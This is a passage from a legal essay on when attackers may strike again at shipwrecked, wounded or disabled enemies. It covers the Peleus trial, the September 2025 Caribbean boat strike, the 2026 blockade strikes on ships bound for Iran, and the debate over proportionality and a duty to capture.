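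A British military court in Hamburg tried Eck and four of his men in October 1945. Eck said he had been trying to destroy the wreckage, not the people. Allied aircraft patrolled the area and had sunk other submarines of the same type, and floating debris would have shown them where to start looking. He also thought the rafts might carry signalling equipment. This version of the argument does not require the survivors to fight again, because the danger comes from other people who might find them or what they are floating on.

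The judge advocate, who advised the court on the law, did not rule out that a man might in some circumstances be entitled to kill an unarmed person to save his own life. But he asked the court to consider whether Eck could have believed that machine-gun fire would remove every trace of a sinking, when patches of oil would almost certainly remain. Eck had also stayed for five hours in a place he considered dangerous, although he could have left at full speed. A U-boat commander who testified for the defence could explain it only by supposing that Eck had lost his nerve.

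The court convicted all five men and sentenced Eck and two others to death. British military courts did not publish reasons for their verdicts, so the conviction establishes only that the excuse that survivors might signal failed on these facts, where the shooting was a poor way to hide the submarine and a better way was available. Just Security goes a little too far in describing the case as a flat rejection of the claim that a commander may target survivors for that reason.

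### The boat strike of 2 September 2025

On the night of 1 September 2025, a speedboat with eleven people aboard left San Juan de Unare, on the Venezuelan coast. The Trump administration said they were smuggling drugs for Tren de Aragua, a Venezuelan gang. *Top Pentagon Official Admits Boat Strike May Have Killed Victims of Human Trafficking* (Turse, 2026) reports that an American special operations plane that looked like a civilian aircraft flew low enough for the people on the boat to notice it, and the boat turned back towards Venezuela.

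Admiral Frank Bradley, then head of Joint Special Operations Command, oversaw the mission from Fort Bragg, North Carolina. The first munition exploded above the boat, killing nine people and cutting the hull apart. Two men survived on the severed bow, shirtless and unarmed, according to people who described the video to Reuters (TRT World, *Secret US strike footage shows suspected drug boat survivors killed in Caribbean operation*). As they drifted, Bradley consulted his command's senior lawyer and then ordered another strike, which killed both men. Two more missiles sank what was left of the boat.

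The public has never seen the footage of the second strike. Most of what is known about the time between the strikes comes from people who watched the video or heard Bradley brief members of Congress privately on 4 December 2025. These people disagree about several things, and many of them spoke anonymously.

Anderson and Orpett put the interval between the first and second strikes at about 41 minutes. Sources in The Intercept's *Boat Strike Survivors Clung to Wreckage for Some 45 Minutes* (2025) said 45, and one added that the smoke had cleared for at least 35 of those minutes. Representative Adam Smith, the senior Democrat on the House Armed Services Committee, spoke of 48 minutes of video, and a Reuters source spoke of about an hour. The difference matters little legally, because even 41 minutes left time to think.

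An early justification for the strike was that the men seemed to be signalling for backup. Mediaite's *Top Admiral Admits Narco-Boat Strike Survivors Killed Couldn’t Call for Help* relays a CNN report that Bradley told lawmakers the pair did not appear to have a radio or other communications device. If they had none, their waving was the only evidence that they were summoning other traffickers.

Senator Tom Cotton, a Republican who saw the video, said the men were trying to turn over a boat loaded with drugs "so they could stay in the fight". The Reuters source also said they tried to flip it and failed. Three people familiar with Bradley's briefings told The Intercept there was no evidence of this, and one said they "certainly did not try to flip the boat". A source for CBS News' *U.S. military blows up alleged drug-smuggling boat in Caribbean Sea* said only that they were trying to climb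 back on. People watching a silent aerial video could easily describe the same scramble in any of these ways.

Smith said that the men were not signalling to anybody. In The Intercept's *U.S. Military Killed Boat Strike Survivors for Not Surrendering Correctly*, five people familiar with the briefings said that the men waved, presumably at the American aircraft above them, and all five took this as a request for help, rescue or surrender. An official familiar with Bradley's thinking said that Bradley had not perceived the waving as a "two-arm surrender". A lawmaker who watched the video thought that at least one of the men had used both arms.

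Four former military lawyers criticised the "two-arm" explanation to The Intercept, and two of them called it ridiculous. The explanation is also irrelevant, because two men adrift on a piece of a boat were shipwrecked regardless of what they did with their arms. They may not have known they were under attack. Just Security suggests that they could have blamed a failed engine or a floating munition, and seeing a plane disguised as a civilian one would not have changed their minds.

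### The reasons for the second strike

According to accounts of his briefings, Bradley gave two main reasons. He believed that the part of the boat still afloat held cocaine, and he said the survivors could have drifted ashore or met another vessel, then gone on trafficking. One of The Intercept's sources said Bradley also spoke of the men rejoining "the fight". Cotton and several other Republicans defended his decision on similar grounds.

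Traffickers could recover the cocaine only if the current carried the broken hull to shore or to another boat, they found it before anyone else did, and the cocaine was still saleable. Bradley and General Dan Caine, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, reportedly testified that the boat was inoperable. One of The Intercept's sources said there were no other vessels in the area. Recovery was therefore less likely than in the Bismarck Sea, would probably have taken longer, and depended almost entirely on luck or on help the men had no obvious way to call for.

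American forces could also have prevented it without killing anyone. They were watching the wreck, and Secretary of State Marco Rubio had said that they could have intercepted the boat even before the first strike. The campaign's later conduct supports the critics by showing that rescue was feasible. After a strike on a semi-submersible on 16 October 2025, US forces rescued two survivors and sent them home to Colombia and Ecuador. Eleven days later they alerted the Mexican navy to a survivor of another strike, although searchers never found him. An official told The Intercept that this proved the military knew the first killings were wrong, but the circumstances or the orders may have changed.

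The argument also fails when it is based on hostile acts. If the men did try to right the hull, they were doing what anyone in the water would do with the only thing that floated. Anderson and Orpett observe that the attempt could count as hostile only if smuggling drugs is itself an armed attack and the men were still able to carry on smuggling. They also note that the Department of Defense manual cites orders to fire on the shipwrecked as an example of clearly illegal orders.

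Lack of time or information does not explain the decision. Bradley had a clear picture for most of the interval, faced no reported threat to his forces, and had a lawyer in the room. According to a lawmaker he briefed, Bradley said that the lawyer considered a second strike lawful and that nobody objected after an initial debate. The lawyer's exact advice is not public. The Pentagon had also made contingency plans for survivors, according to a source in ABC News' *New details emerge about controversial Sept. 2 strike on alleged drug boat* (2025).

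More footage did not settle the matter for people watching afterwards either. Lawrence (2025) reported in *Group of lawmakers will be shown full video of controversial U.S. boat strike* that reactions to the video mostly followed party lines, with Republicans seeing a legitimate strike and Democrats a potential war crime. They disagreed largely about what counts as being in the fight, which a better camera would not have resolved. Someone would still have to define that for a machine with perfect sensors. The case also counts against assuming that a human decision, or a pause before it, is enough to protect survivors, though it is only one case, and people also decided on the rescue six weeks later.

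### Whether the wreck was the target

A second defence is that the survivors were bystanders to an attack on the wreck, rather than targets as in the argument from recovery. Bradley's stated aim of destroying the vessel and its cocaine fits this defence. So does the White House's account, which *Pentagon watchdog to evaluate U.S. military's boat strikes in Latin America* (Finley, 2026) describes as a claim of self-defence to ensure that the boat was destroyed. If the wreck was the target, the deaths of the two men were incidental effects, which Article 41 does not forbid.

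For this defence to work, the wreck must first be a military objective. A classified opinion from the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel reportedly says that the drugs are lawful targets because their sale pays for the cartels' side of an armed conflict. The United States has come to accept attacks on objects that generate revenue for an enemy's war effort, but not all countries or legal scholars agree. Just Security objects that the drug money enriches criminals and does not pay for military operations against the United States.

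Even if the target had been lawful, the attacker would still have had to weigh the expected deaths of protected people against the military advantage. The advantage here was destroying any cocaine left in the remaining quarter of the boat after an explosion and 41 minutes in the sea. That cocaine may not have been bound for the United States. The boat's cargo was reportedly going to Suriname, and American drug officials say in a news report archived by Airwars, a group that monitors civilian harm, that routes through Suriname mainly serve Europe. Just Security suggests that the military could have dropped a raft and let the men get clear before striking again.

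The military was probably also not aiming only at the wreck. Officials told The Intercept that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had signed an order in August 2025 directing special operations forces to sink suspected smuggling boats, destroy their cargo and kill their crews. If that is accurate, the crew were targets from the start, and it would be odd to treat them as bystanders once they were shipwrecked.

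Eck made a similar claim about the wreckage of the *Peleus*, and he was in more danger. Aircraft could have found and sunk his submarine, but nothing in the public accounts suggests that the broken hull could have harmed Bradley's forces.

### Whether the law of war applied

All these arguments assume that the United States is at war with the cartels, because the law of war doesn't permit killing smugglers outside an armed conflict. The administration told Congress in October 2025 that the cartels' smuggling amounted to an armed attack and that the United States was in a non-international armed conflict with them, meaning a war against groups that aren't states.

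Under the usual test, such a conflict requires protracted armed violence between a government and an organised armed group. Anderson and Orpett think neither part was met when the first missile hit. Selling cocaine to willing buyers is not armed violence in any ordinary sense, and American intelligence agencies had reportedly judged Tren de Aragua too decentralised to have a coherent command structure. The administration has reportedly responded by comparing drugs such as fentanyl to chemical weapons. That comparison is weak because smugglers generally want their customers to survive and keep buying.

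If there was no armed conflict, the rules for policing applied, and killing the first nine people was almost certainly unlawful too. The duty to help people in distress at sea also applies in peacetime. According to Just Security, the US Navy court-martialled the captain of the USS *Dubuque* in 1988 for giving too little help to Vietnamese refugees adrift in the South China Sea.

Treating smuggling as combat makes the argument from recovery far easier to use. A soldier leaves the fight when he can no longer shoot or help others to shoot. If carrying cargo is fighting, a smuggler could return to the fight as soon as he gets back on a boat or other floating object, and it is hard to see how he could show that he had stopped. It is also unclear whether the two men were smugglers. Turse reports that a senior officer told a closed briefing that some of those killed in the strikes may have been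 victims of human trafficking, which could explain why eleven people were on a boat that usually needs a crew of two or three.

### Inquiries, lawsuits and the unreleased video

The House and Senate armed services committees were due to see the full video on 17 December 2025. President Trump had said he would have no problem releasing it, but Hegseth refused to make it public. It was still unreleased on the first anniversary of the strike, according to Democracy Now!'s *Went to Sea and Never Came Back* (2026). The *New York Times* sued for the full-length strike videos, and the Pentagon told the judge in July 2026 that they contain classified details, according to Berg's *DOD Says Boat Strike Videos Sought By NYT Are Classified* (2026).

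In May 2026, the Pentagon's inspector general announced an evaluation of whether the military followed its six-phase targeting process, but it will not consider whether the strikes were legal. The office gave no completion date, and in late October *US military says 5 killed by strike on alleged drug boat* (The Korea Times, 2026) still described the review as planned. Separately, the military paused the strikes in late June to evaluate its procedures and help Venezuela after an earthquake. It resumed them in August under revised guidance, according to an official report quoted in *Pentagon Pete's Goons Make Admission About His Big Crusade* (The Daily Beast). The published description of that guidance covers how to identify boats but not what to do about survivors.

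The secret legal opinion may be released first. On 30 September 2026, a federal judge in New York rejected several of the government's reasons for withholding it and ordered officials to give it to him by 14 October so he could decide whether to release it. ACLU's *Court Rejects Bulk of Trump Administration's Rationale for Keeping Boat Strikes Memo Secret* (2026) quotes his finding that the Defense Department had treated the opinion as its effective law on the strikes. The opinion might explain why the administration sees smugglers as combatants. It is less likely to discuss the two survivors, since officials told The Intercept that an assistant attorney general signed it only days after they died.

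The campaign had killed at least 246 people by the start of December 2026, according to CBS News, and had led to two lawsuits over deaths and injuries. Ecuadorian fishermen who survived a strike filed one, and the families of two Trinidadian men killed on 14 October 2025 filed the other. Neither lawsuit concerns the 2 September strike. The Center Square's *U.S. seeks dismissal of lawsuit over deadly boat strikes* reported that the government asked the court to dismiss the families' claim for lack of jurisdiction, without addressing whether the killings were lawful.

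Ben Saul, a United Nations special rapporteur, concluded in September 2026 that the strikes were serial extrajudicial killings. In November Representative Thomas Massie, a Republican, brought eight articles of impeachment against Hegseth. One called the second strike a denial of quarter, a refusal to spare people who are no longer fighting, according to The Rio Times' *Hegseth Impeachment Cites Trinidad Strike* (2026). The House voted 211 to 204 to send the articles to a committee, which stopped them for that Congress. Smith, the incoming chairman of the House Armed Services Committee, has promised to investigate the boat strikes, according to Raw Story's *‘Ugly fight’ looms as Dems vow to rip open Hegseth’s deadly secret war* (2026).

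## Disabled ships, vehicles and aircraft with people aboard

Defenders of the September 2025 boat strike struggled to show that a broken smuggling boat was a military objective. A damaged tank or warship is still a military objective, but the attacker must expect a definite military advantage from hitting it again in its present state.

Destroying a disabled tank usually offers a military advantage, because the enemy can repair it. Armies send recovery vehicles to tow damaged tanks to workshops, and some of those tanks fight again within days. The chance of a return to combat can therefore justify attacking equipment, though it does not justify attacking helpless people. The U.S. Marine Corps' *MCTP 11-10B*, the Marine edition of the U.S. Navy's handbook for commanders, does not require the advantage to be an immediate tactical gain, and the advantage can include the security of the attacking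 force.

The military advantage of attacking a disabled vehicle can still disappear. A burnt-out hull that has lost its turret is scrap, and shelling it again achieves little unless enemy soldiers are using it as cover. An army that controls the ground around a damaged tank can capture it, so blowing it up makes sense mainly if the enemy might retake the position.

### How armies grade damage

Armies describe damage to a vehicle by what the vehicle can no longer do. A mobility kill means the vehicle cannot move under control. A firepower kill means the crew cannot aim and fire its main weapon. In both cases, the crew cannot fix the damage on the spot. A catastrophic kill, or total loss, means the vehicle can neither move nor fire and is not worth repairing.

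None of these grades describes the crew's condition. All four crew members can climb unhurt out of a tank that is damaged beyond repair, and a fragment through an open hatch can kill the driver but leave the tank in working order.

Battle damage assessment means estimating what an attack achieved. In American doctrine, analysts first estimate the physical damage, then what the target can still do, and then how the damage affects the larger system the target belongs to, such as an air-defence network. Staff also check whether the weapon performed as expected, and then recommend for or against another attack. A photograph may show a hole in a hangar roof without showing whether the aircraft inside can fly, so staff may recommend a second strike only because they cannot tell. The commander must separately decide whether another attack would be lawful, since there may now be wounded people at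 the target, or medics who have come to treat them.

A tank gunner has to do all this through a sight in a few seconds. One rule of thumb is to keep firing until the target burns or changes shape. This is a sensible way to tell whether the tank is out of action, but a gunner who relies on it is not looking for the crew.

### A tank that cannot move but can still fire

Suppose a mine breaks the track of a tank on the road into a village. The turret still turns, the gun works, and the three men inside are unhurt. An infantry company 800 metres away has two anti-tank missiles left.

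The tank has suffered a mobility kill but kept all its firepower, so it is now a fixed gun covering the road. If the company has to use that road, the assessment should lead to a recommendation to attack again. If the company can go round behind a ridge, its commander may prefer to save the missiles. The law allows the attack in either case, and the crew are lawful targets too because they can still fight.

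The company's missile jams the turret and knocks the gunner unconscious, leaving him slumped across the engine deck. The other two men jump down and run for the trees without their weapons. Under the U.S. Marine Corps handbook, fleeing is not surrender, even for soldiers who have abandoned their arms, so the company may shoot at both men until they clearly give themselves up. It may not aim at the gunner, but the tank underneath him is still a military objective because the enemy could tow it away after dark.

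### Wounded men beside a lawful target

The treaty rule on proportionality does not settle whether the company may destroy the tank with the gunner on it, because the rule mentions only harm to civilians and the gunner is a soldier. The rule, in Additional Protocol I, forbids an attack when the expected harm to civilians would be excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage the attacker anticipates.

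Sari and Tinkler, a law lecturer and a Royal Air Force legal officer, examine this gap in *Collateral Damage and the Enemy*, prompted by a real targeting query. In their example, an air strike kills or incapacitates every fighter in a group except one, who mounts a heavy machine gun and fires on friendly troops. A second air strike is the safest way to stop him, but it may kill the wounded men around him.

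The December 2016 edition of the US Department of Defense manual requires commanders to take feasible precautions to reduce harm to protected people, apparently including these wounded men. It generally does not require commanders to count the men in the proportionality test, because wounded and shipwrecked combatants "are deemed to have accepted the risk" of further injury by being close to military operations.

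Commanders may still choose to count them as a matter of policy. Adams describes an American policy that did so and illustrates it with an invented example. A B-1 bomber is about to strike a building for the second time when the officer in charge learns that an Islamic State fighter there is wounded. Under the policy he counts as a noncombatant, so only the Secretary of Defense can approve the strike, and there is no time to ask. The bomber leaves, the man dies after several hours of suffering, and his comrades carry off the weapons. Adams uses the case to argue that the policy goes further than the law requires. Restraint looks pointless in this example because the man is dying, and it would look much better if his wound were treatable.

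Lawfare's *Transatlantic Workshop on International Law and Armed Conflict* raises a more practical objection. After the first salvo, attackers can reasonably assume that some of the enemy are wounded. If the wounded counted in the proportionality assessment, soldiers would have to make that assessment throughout the rest of the fight, which is not how armies operate.

The ICRC takes the opposite view, arguing that the duty to respect and protect the wounded requires attackers to count them, along with military medics, as part of the expected harm. The *San Remo Manual on International Law Applicable to Armed Conflicts at Sea*, from the International Institute of Humanitarian Law, also includes protected people other than civilians in its definition of collateral casualties.

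Sari and Tinkler reach a similar result, relying mainly on military necessity, which forbids unnecessary destruction. They argue that an attacker must reduce the harm to helpless combatants to what is unavoidable, then justify what remains by the military benefit. They also point out that the proportionality rule serves partly to permit some incidental harm to civilians, so if it doesn't cover wounded combatants, it is unclear what permits an attacker to harm them at all. The International Criminal Court's definition of the crime of killing someone hors de combat does not distinguish between direct and incidental harm.

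The argument that people aboard accepted the risk is weak, because conscripts did not choose to be aboard and an unconscious man cannot leave. American doctrine also applies the idea unevenly. Just Security noted that the manual excluded civilians who work in munitions factories from the calculation, but the 2022 U.S. Marine Corps handbook requires commanders to count civilian workers at a military objective unless they are taking a direct part in hostilities.

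The practical objection is stronger, but mainly for soldiers under fire. Silencing a machine gun is worth so much that nobody needs a careful calculation, and Sari and Tinkler's rule would presumably allow the second strike in their own example. The damaged tank is different because the company may be able to wait. If the enemy cannot tow the tank away before dark, even the American duty to take precautions suggests holding fire until medics have removed the gunner. The two sides disagree in practice only when waiting is impossible and the gain is small. If the company must leave in five minutes and the tank would need months of repair, the American manual would probably allow the attack, and the ICRC's approach probably would not.

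Once a vessel is a lawful target, the American handbook does not generally require commanders to assess the people aboard individually unless they have particular information about them. This is realistic, because nobody outside a warship can see who is lying wounded below deck. This exemption does not extend to survivors in the water, whom an attacker can often see.

Submarines and aircraft often can't rescue survivors safely. When they can't, the handbook requires the crew to report the survivors' location at the first opportunity to someone who can help.

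### Aircrew who bail out

A damaged military aircraft is a lawful target, and so is the pilot while he stays in it. According to the U.S. Marine Corps handbook, airmen often pursue a damaged aircraft until they destroy it, because they cannot verify whether it can still fight and cannot enforce a surrender. Surrender in the air is rare, but airmen must respect a genuine offer if circumstances allow them to enforce the surrender.

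Once a pilot or anyone else parachutes from an aircraft in distress, Article 42 of Additional Protocol I forbids attacking them on the way down. The handbook has the same rule, with an exception for those who fight during the descent. A parachutist who lands in enemy territory must be given a chance to surrender before being attacked, unless he is plainly committing a hostile act. By contrast, an infantryman has to make the first move to surrender, as does a tank crewman who has just climbed out of a burning tank.

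A healthy pilot who parachutes down behind his own lines may be flying again the next day. When states negotiated the Protocol, they considered an exception allowing attacks on such pilots, but rejected it. Paratroopers get no similar protection because their jump is part of an attack. Enemy troops may shoot them in the air and on the ground unless they clearly surrender in time.

### Warships that surrender and warships that fight on

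A captain can surrender a whole ship. In the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries he did this by lowering its flag, known as striking the colours. Continuing to fire after that violated international standards, according to Naval History and Heritage Command's *The U.S. Understanding of the Laws of Naval Warfare*. A white flag was then only a request to talk, which the other side could ignore. The modern U.S. Marine Corps handbook lists a white flag as a sign of surrender, along with hauling down the ship's own flag, taking to lifeboats, or stopping the engines and responding to the attacker's signals. A submarine can also show surrender by surfacing. The attack must stop once the ship has clearly shown that it is ready to surrender.

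A warship that has not surrendered remains a target even while it is sinking. On 27 May 1941, British ships silenced the main guns of the German battleship *Bismarck* in about three-quarters of an hour. Its flag was still flying, and they kept firing. Many of the men below deck must have been wounded or trapped by then, but the British were attacking the ship and could not see them. After it sank, two British ships rescued about 110 men, then left hundreds in the water because they suspected a submarine was nearby.

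On 18 April 1988, the crew of the Iranian fast attack ship *Joshan* ignored three warnings and fired a missile that narrowly missed an American cruiser. TWZ's *USS Spruance Blasting A Ship With Its Deck Gun Is A First* recounts that American warships crippled the *Joshan* with missiles, then sank the burning ship with gunfire.

### Firing only to disable

The US Navy's next known use of a deck gun against another ship had a much narrower aim. On 19 April 2026, six days after the United States began blockading Iranian ports, the destroyer USS *Spruance* intercepted the *Touska*, an Iranian-flagged cargo ship bound for Bandar Abbas. The crew ignored warnings for six hours, and the destroyer then told them to evacuate the engine room, according to US Central Command's *U.S. Forces Disable Vessel Attempting to Enter Iranian Port, Violate Blockade* (2026). TRT World reported that the *Spruance*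 fired several 5-inch rounds into the engine room. The *Touska* stayed afloat, and American forces boarded and seized it.

The U.S. Marine Corps handbook permits attacks that destroy an enemy merchant ship if the ship persistently refuses to stop. It is more restrictive about neutral merchant ships that breach a blockade. These are normally captured, but force may be used against a ship that resists capture.

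Fire meant only to disable a ship can still kill its crew. On 9 June an American aircraft hit the engine room of the tanker *Settebello*, and three Indian seafarers died, one of them an engine fitter. Omani forces rescued the other 25 people aboard. A seafarers' union leader objected that engine rooms are full of fuel and other combustible material, according to Hindustan Times' *Three Indian seafarers killed in US tanker attack near Oman*. CENTCOM said the crew had repeatedly failed to comply with directions, but its announcement did not mention an order to clear the engine room. A day earlier, all 24 crew of the *Marivex* survived a similar strike, according to Israel National News' *3 Indians killed in US strike on ship violating Iran blockade*.

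The United States lifted the blockade during talks with Iran in the summer and resumed it on 14 July. Scripps News' *US military disables merchant ship trying to run blockade of Iranian ports* counted at least 15 disabled ships by late November. Another followed on 6 December. By then, American forces had turned back 166 ships since July, according to Fabian's *US military says it struck tanker in Gulf of Oman* (2026). Most details of the strikes come from CENTCOM, often through news reports such as Reuters' *US military says it disabled cargo vessel in Gulf of Oman* (2026), Shafaq News' *CENTCOM disables cargo ship's engine near Iran blockade* (2026) and The Vanguard USA's *CENTCOM disables cargo ship trying to run Iran blockade*.

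| Date in 2026 | Ship | Reported warnings | Part hit | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 19 April | *Touska* | Six hours of warnings, then an order to clear the engine room | Engine room | CENTCOM |
| 6 May | *Hasna* | Repeated | Rudder | CENTCOM |
| 8 May | *Sea Star III* and *Sevda* | Not described | Smokestacks | CENTCOM |
| 29 May | *Lian Star* | More than 20 | Engine room | CENTCOM |
| 2 June | *Lexie* | Repeated over 24 hours | Engine room | CENTCOM |
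| 8 June | *Marivex* | Crew ignored directions | Engineering and steering spaces | Israel National News |
| 9 June | *Settebello* | Crew repeatedly ignored directions | Engine room | CENTCOM |
| 10 June | *Jalveer* | Crew repeatedly ignored directions | Engine room | CENTCOM |
| 15 July | *Belma* | Multiple | Smokestack | CENTCOM |
| 11 August | *Vela Nova* | Repeated | Engine room | Shafaq News |
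| 10 October | *Ocean Molica* | Repeated | Stern | The Vanguard USA |
| 7 November | *Huda* | Order to leave the targeted spaces | Stern | Reuters |
| 26 November | *Pacific Archer* | Not described | Stern | Scripps News |
| 6 December | *Fogas* | Crew repeatedly ignored directions | Not stated | Fabian |

CENTCOM reported no injuries to the crews of the *Ocean Molica* and the *Pacific Archer*, both hit in the stern. The deaths on the *Settebello* may have prompted the change of aiming point, although a helicopter fired at another engine room in August.

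Disabling fire has an unusually clear stopping point, which is when the ship loses propulsion. If the ship is still heading for port after the first hit, the attacker has the same reason to fire again. An attacker can observe this from outside without judging anyone's wounds or intentions. This test works only when the attacker just wants to stop the ship, and American forces did not always stop there. Rediff's *US strikes cargo ship for breaching Gulf of Oman blockade* (2026) reports that they also destroyed ten Iranian tankers that CENTCOM linked to a smuggling network run by Iran's Revolutionary Guard.

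## What proportionality says about a second shot

An attacker who only wants to stop a ship can cease fire when its engine dies, but the law of war has no general rule limiting a soldier to the force needed to stop an enemy fighter. Lawyers use the word "proportionality" for three different limits on force, and under the one that governs attacks in war, the enemy fighter's own life does not count.

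### Three rules with one name

In the law of war, proportionality requires an attacker to weigh his military advantage against the expected harm to civilians and, some lawyers say, to helpless combatants. Harm to the fighter he is targeting does not count. Ten soldiers who fire at one enemy rifleman in an empty field cannot break this rule, however much ammunition they use.

In self-defence, proportionality limits force to what will end the threat. A defender may shoot a man who attacks her with a knife, but she must stop once the danger has passed, because she is no longer defending anyone. The test is how a reasonable person would have seen the threat. In 2019, the Fifth Circuit, a US federal appeals court, decided a case in which police officers shot at a man who had pointed a pistol towards one of them, and they kept firing until he fell. The pistol was a BB gun. A security guard had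 told one officer this, but that officer could not verify it and did not tell the others. Under a self-defence test, their mistake about the gun matters only if it was unreasonable.

The rule for law enforcement is stricter. United Nations principles from 1990 allow officials to shoot with intent to kill only when strictly unavoidable to protect life. Police normally aim to arrest someone, so an officer must also consider whether giving a warning, taking cover or waiting a few more seconds would protect everyone just as well.

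Suppose a man with a rifle steps into an alley thirty metres from an armed patrol. The patrol shoots him in the shoulder and he falls, dropping the rifle within arm's reach. Nobody else is in the alley. The table shows when the patrol may shoot him again. The column for war assumes he is an enemy fighter whom the patrol may attack because he belongs to the enemy's forces.

| What the man does next | Attack in war | Self-defence | Law enforcement |
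|---|---|---|---|
| Lies unconscious | Forbidden | Forbidden | Forbidden |
| Lies still but conscious | Disputed | Only if he seems about to go for the rifle | Only if nothing less would protect life |
| Reaches for the rifle | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed if nothing less would stop him in time |
| Runs away without the rifle | Allowed | Forbidden | Forbidden unless his escape would endanger life |

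In every column, the man may not be shot while he is unconscious, but in war this protection comes from Article 41 rather than proportionality. The answers differ most if he runs away. The law of war allows the patrol to attack him as a retreating soldier, while a police officer who shot him in the back would probably face a murder charge.

The hardest case is the man who lies still with his eyes open. In war, whether the patrol may shoot him again depends on a presumption disputed by Reitz and Montazzoli, two American military lawyers who disagree about how badly hurt a man must be before soldiers must stop attacking him. Under self-defence, the patrol must look for a sign that he is reaching for the rifle. Under the police rule, they would also have to consider alternatives to shooting. Several people behind a wall with their weapons trained on him can wait for his hand to move, but a lone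 officer standing in the open two metres away has much less time to react.

If a family is behind a thin wall at the end of the alley, the law-of-war rule applies, and it may forbid the second shot even if it allowed the first. The man is already down, so another bullet gains the patrol less, but the danger to the family is the same. Some states judge military advantage over a whole attack rather than bullet by bullet. That is sensible for two shots half a second apart, but less convincing when a soldier has stopped, looked at the man and decided to fire again.

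Which column applies depends on the conflict and the soldier's orders. Troops fighting a declared hostile force are in the first column, but the same troops may be much closer to the third when they run a checkpoint in a town their army has occupied for a year.

### Whether soldiers must capture when they need not kill

Some lawyers think the column for war is too permissive, and that even a lawful target may not be killed when killing him serves no purpose. The ICRC's *Direct Participation in Hostilities*, published in 2009 after several years of expert meetings, takes this position in Section IX. Nils Melzer, the ICRC legal adviser who wrote the guidance, also wrote the *Summary Report* on the last of those meetings (Melzer 2008), which includes a section on restraints on force in direct attacks.

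Section IX begins with the treaties, which ban certain weapons and methods, such as poison and orders to take no prisoners, but do not otherwise specify how much force a soldier may use against a legitimate target. They leave enemy fighters without protection from attack, but the ICRC argues that this does not create a right to kill them without further thought. It relies on two principles that underlie the law of war. Military necessity permits only the force required to defeat the enemy, and humanity forbids suffering, injury and destruction that this purpose does not require. On the ICRC's reading, the two principles together limit force against any lawful target to what is actually necessary in the circumstances.

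One of the ICRC's examples is an unarmed civilian who sits in a restaurant and radios targeting information to an attacking air force. He is taking part in hostilities, so his enemies may attack him. But if they firmly control the neighbourhood, they may be able to arrest him at no extra risk to themselves or anyone else. In that case, the ICRC would not let them shoot him.

The guidance does not require soldiers to take additional risks to capture an armed enemy alive, and it says the two principles will probably add little in large battles between organised forces. It quotes Jean Pictet, a leading ICRC jurist, who thought that soldiers should, where they could, capture an enemy rather than wound him, and wound him rather than kill him. The experts generally agreed that this approach would not work on a conventional battlefield.

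The participants at the meetings disagreed about almost everything else in the section. One group held that soldiers must capture a lawful target rather than kill him if they can, and another insisted that they have no such duty. According to the ICRC, however, nobody claimed that a soldier may kill when there is manifestly no military need. This agreement may be narrower than it looks, because a lawyer who thinks that every living enemy soldier is a future danger will hardly ever find a case where the need is manifestly absent.

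The ICRC also cites an Israeli High Court ruling that forbids attacks on civilians who are taking part in hostilities if a less harmful means is available. The court added that arrest may be impossible, or so dangerous to soldiers that the law does not require it. The ruling supports the ICRC's restaurant example well, but it is weaker support for a duty towards regular soldiers, because the court was dealing with civilians and thought arrest most practical in occupied territory.

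In *The Power to Kill or Capture Enemy Combatants* (2013), Ryan Goodman, a law professor at New York University, looked for a firmer legal basis in what states had agreed. He concluded that the treaties they negotiated include restraints on deadly force. He relied partly on Article 35(2) of Additional Protocol I, which prohibits weapons and methods of warfare that cause superfluous injury or unnecessary suffering. If "methods" includes the choice to kill a man whom soldiers could just as well capture, the treaty already requires them to capture him.

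Goodman's *Guest Post* (2013) limited the duty to cases where killing is manifestly unnecessary. On Lawfare he gave the example of a capture that would be equally effective and would put none of the attacker's forces at risk. He called this the "lesser evil" rule. A companion article in Slate, aimed at American drone strikes, had the subtitle "the standard rule is capture, not kill", which Anderson reproduced in *Readings* (2013). The subtitle overstated Goodman's case, since in most fighting a capture puts somebody at risk.

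Critics disputed both Goodman's sources and his conclusion. Kevin Jon Heller, in *A Response to Goodman About the (Supposed) Duty to Capture* (Opinio Juris, 2013), argued that a passage Goodman had cited from the jurist Henri Meyrowitz was about weapons that disable a soldier and then inevitably kill him after the battle, not about a decision to kill instead of capture. Corn, Blank and two other American law professors rejected the duty to capture outright in *Belligerent Targeting and the Invalidity of a Least Harmful Means Rule* (2013). They argued that soldiers may use lethal force as a first resort against an identified enemy until he is hors de combat, and that a man who is neither disabled nor surrendering is not hors de combat.

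Michael Schmitt, an American specialist in the law of war, took a position between them. In *Wound, capture, or kill* (2013), he denied that the law obliges soldiers to minimise harm to enemy fighters or to capture them whenever they can. But he was willing to treat a fighter as hors de combat once his enemies have effectively captured him, even if nobody has physically seized him yet. He acknowledged that this would often lead to the same result as Goodman's rule.

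Goodman and the ICRC think a man can be a lawful target and still be someone soldiers may not kill, because in their view necessity limits each use of force. Schmitt thinks states took necessity and humanity into account when they wrote the specific rules, so a soldier who obeys those rules does not have to apply the principles again before each shot. On this view, a fighter is protected only if he has stopped being a lawful target. If a platoon has quietly surrounded a house where an unarmed enemy officer is asleep, Goodman would call the officer a target whom the platoon must capture. Schmitt could call him a captive already, much as de Preux did when he wrote about the soldier surprised in his sleep.

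Schmitt's approach seems legally safer because it builds on a rule that nearly every state accepts. Its weakness is that "effectively captured" has no clear boundary, and a lawyer who interpreted it broadly enough would arrive at the same duty as Goodman's.

The two theories would lead to the same result for most second shots. Once a man has been hit and soldiers are standing over him with his rifle in their hands, he is in their power and both theories protect him. If he is thirty metres away with the rifle beside him, capturing him means walking up to him, which is dangerous, so neither theory protects him. The theories differ mainly over unwounded men whom the attacker could seize easily but has not yet cornered. An armed drone makes Goodman's condition about risk easier to satisfy, since nobody dies if the drone is lost, but a drone operating alone usually cannot take a prisoner.

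### Police officers who fire again

American courts have examined follow-up shots more closely than military courts have, helped by dashboard and body cameras. Most of the cases are lawsuits under the Fourth Amendment, which forbids unreasonable seizures, and the courts treat a police shooting as a seizure. Their test is closer to self-defence than to strict necessity. A judge asks whether a reasonable officer at the scene could have seen a serious threat, and does not require the least forceful response that might have worked. The courts have therefore had to decide when a threat ends, though their rulings do not bind soldiers attacking an enemy in war.

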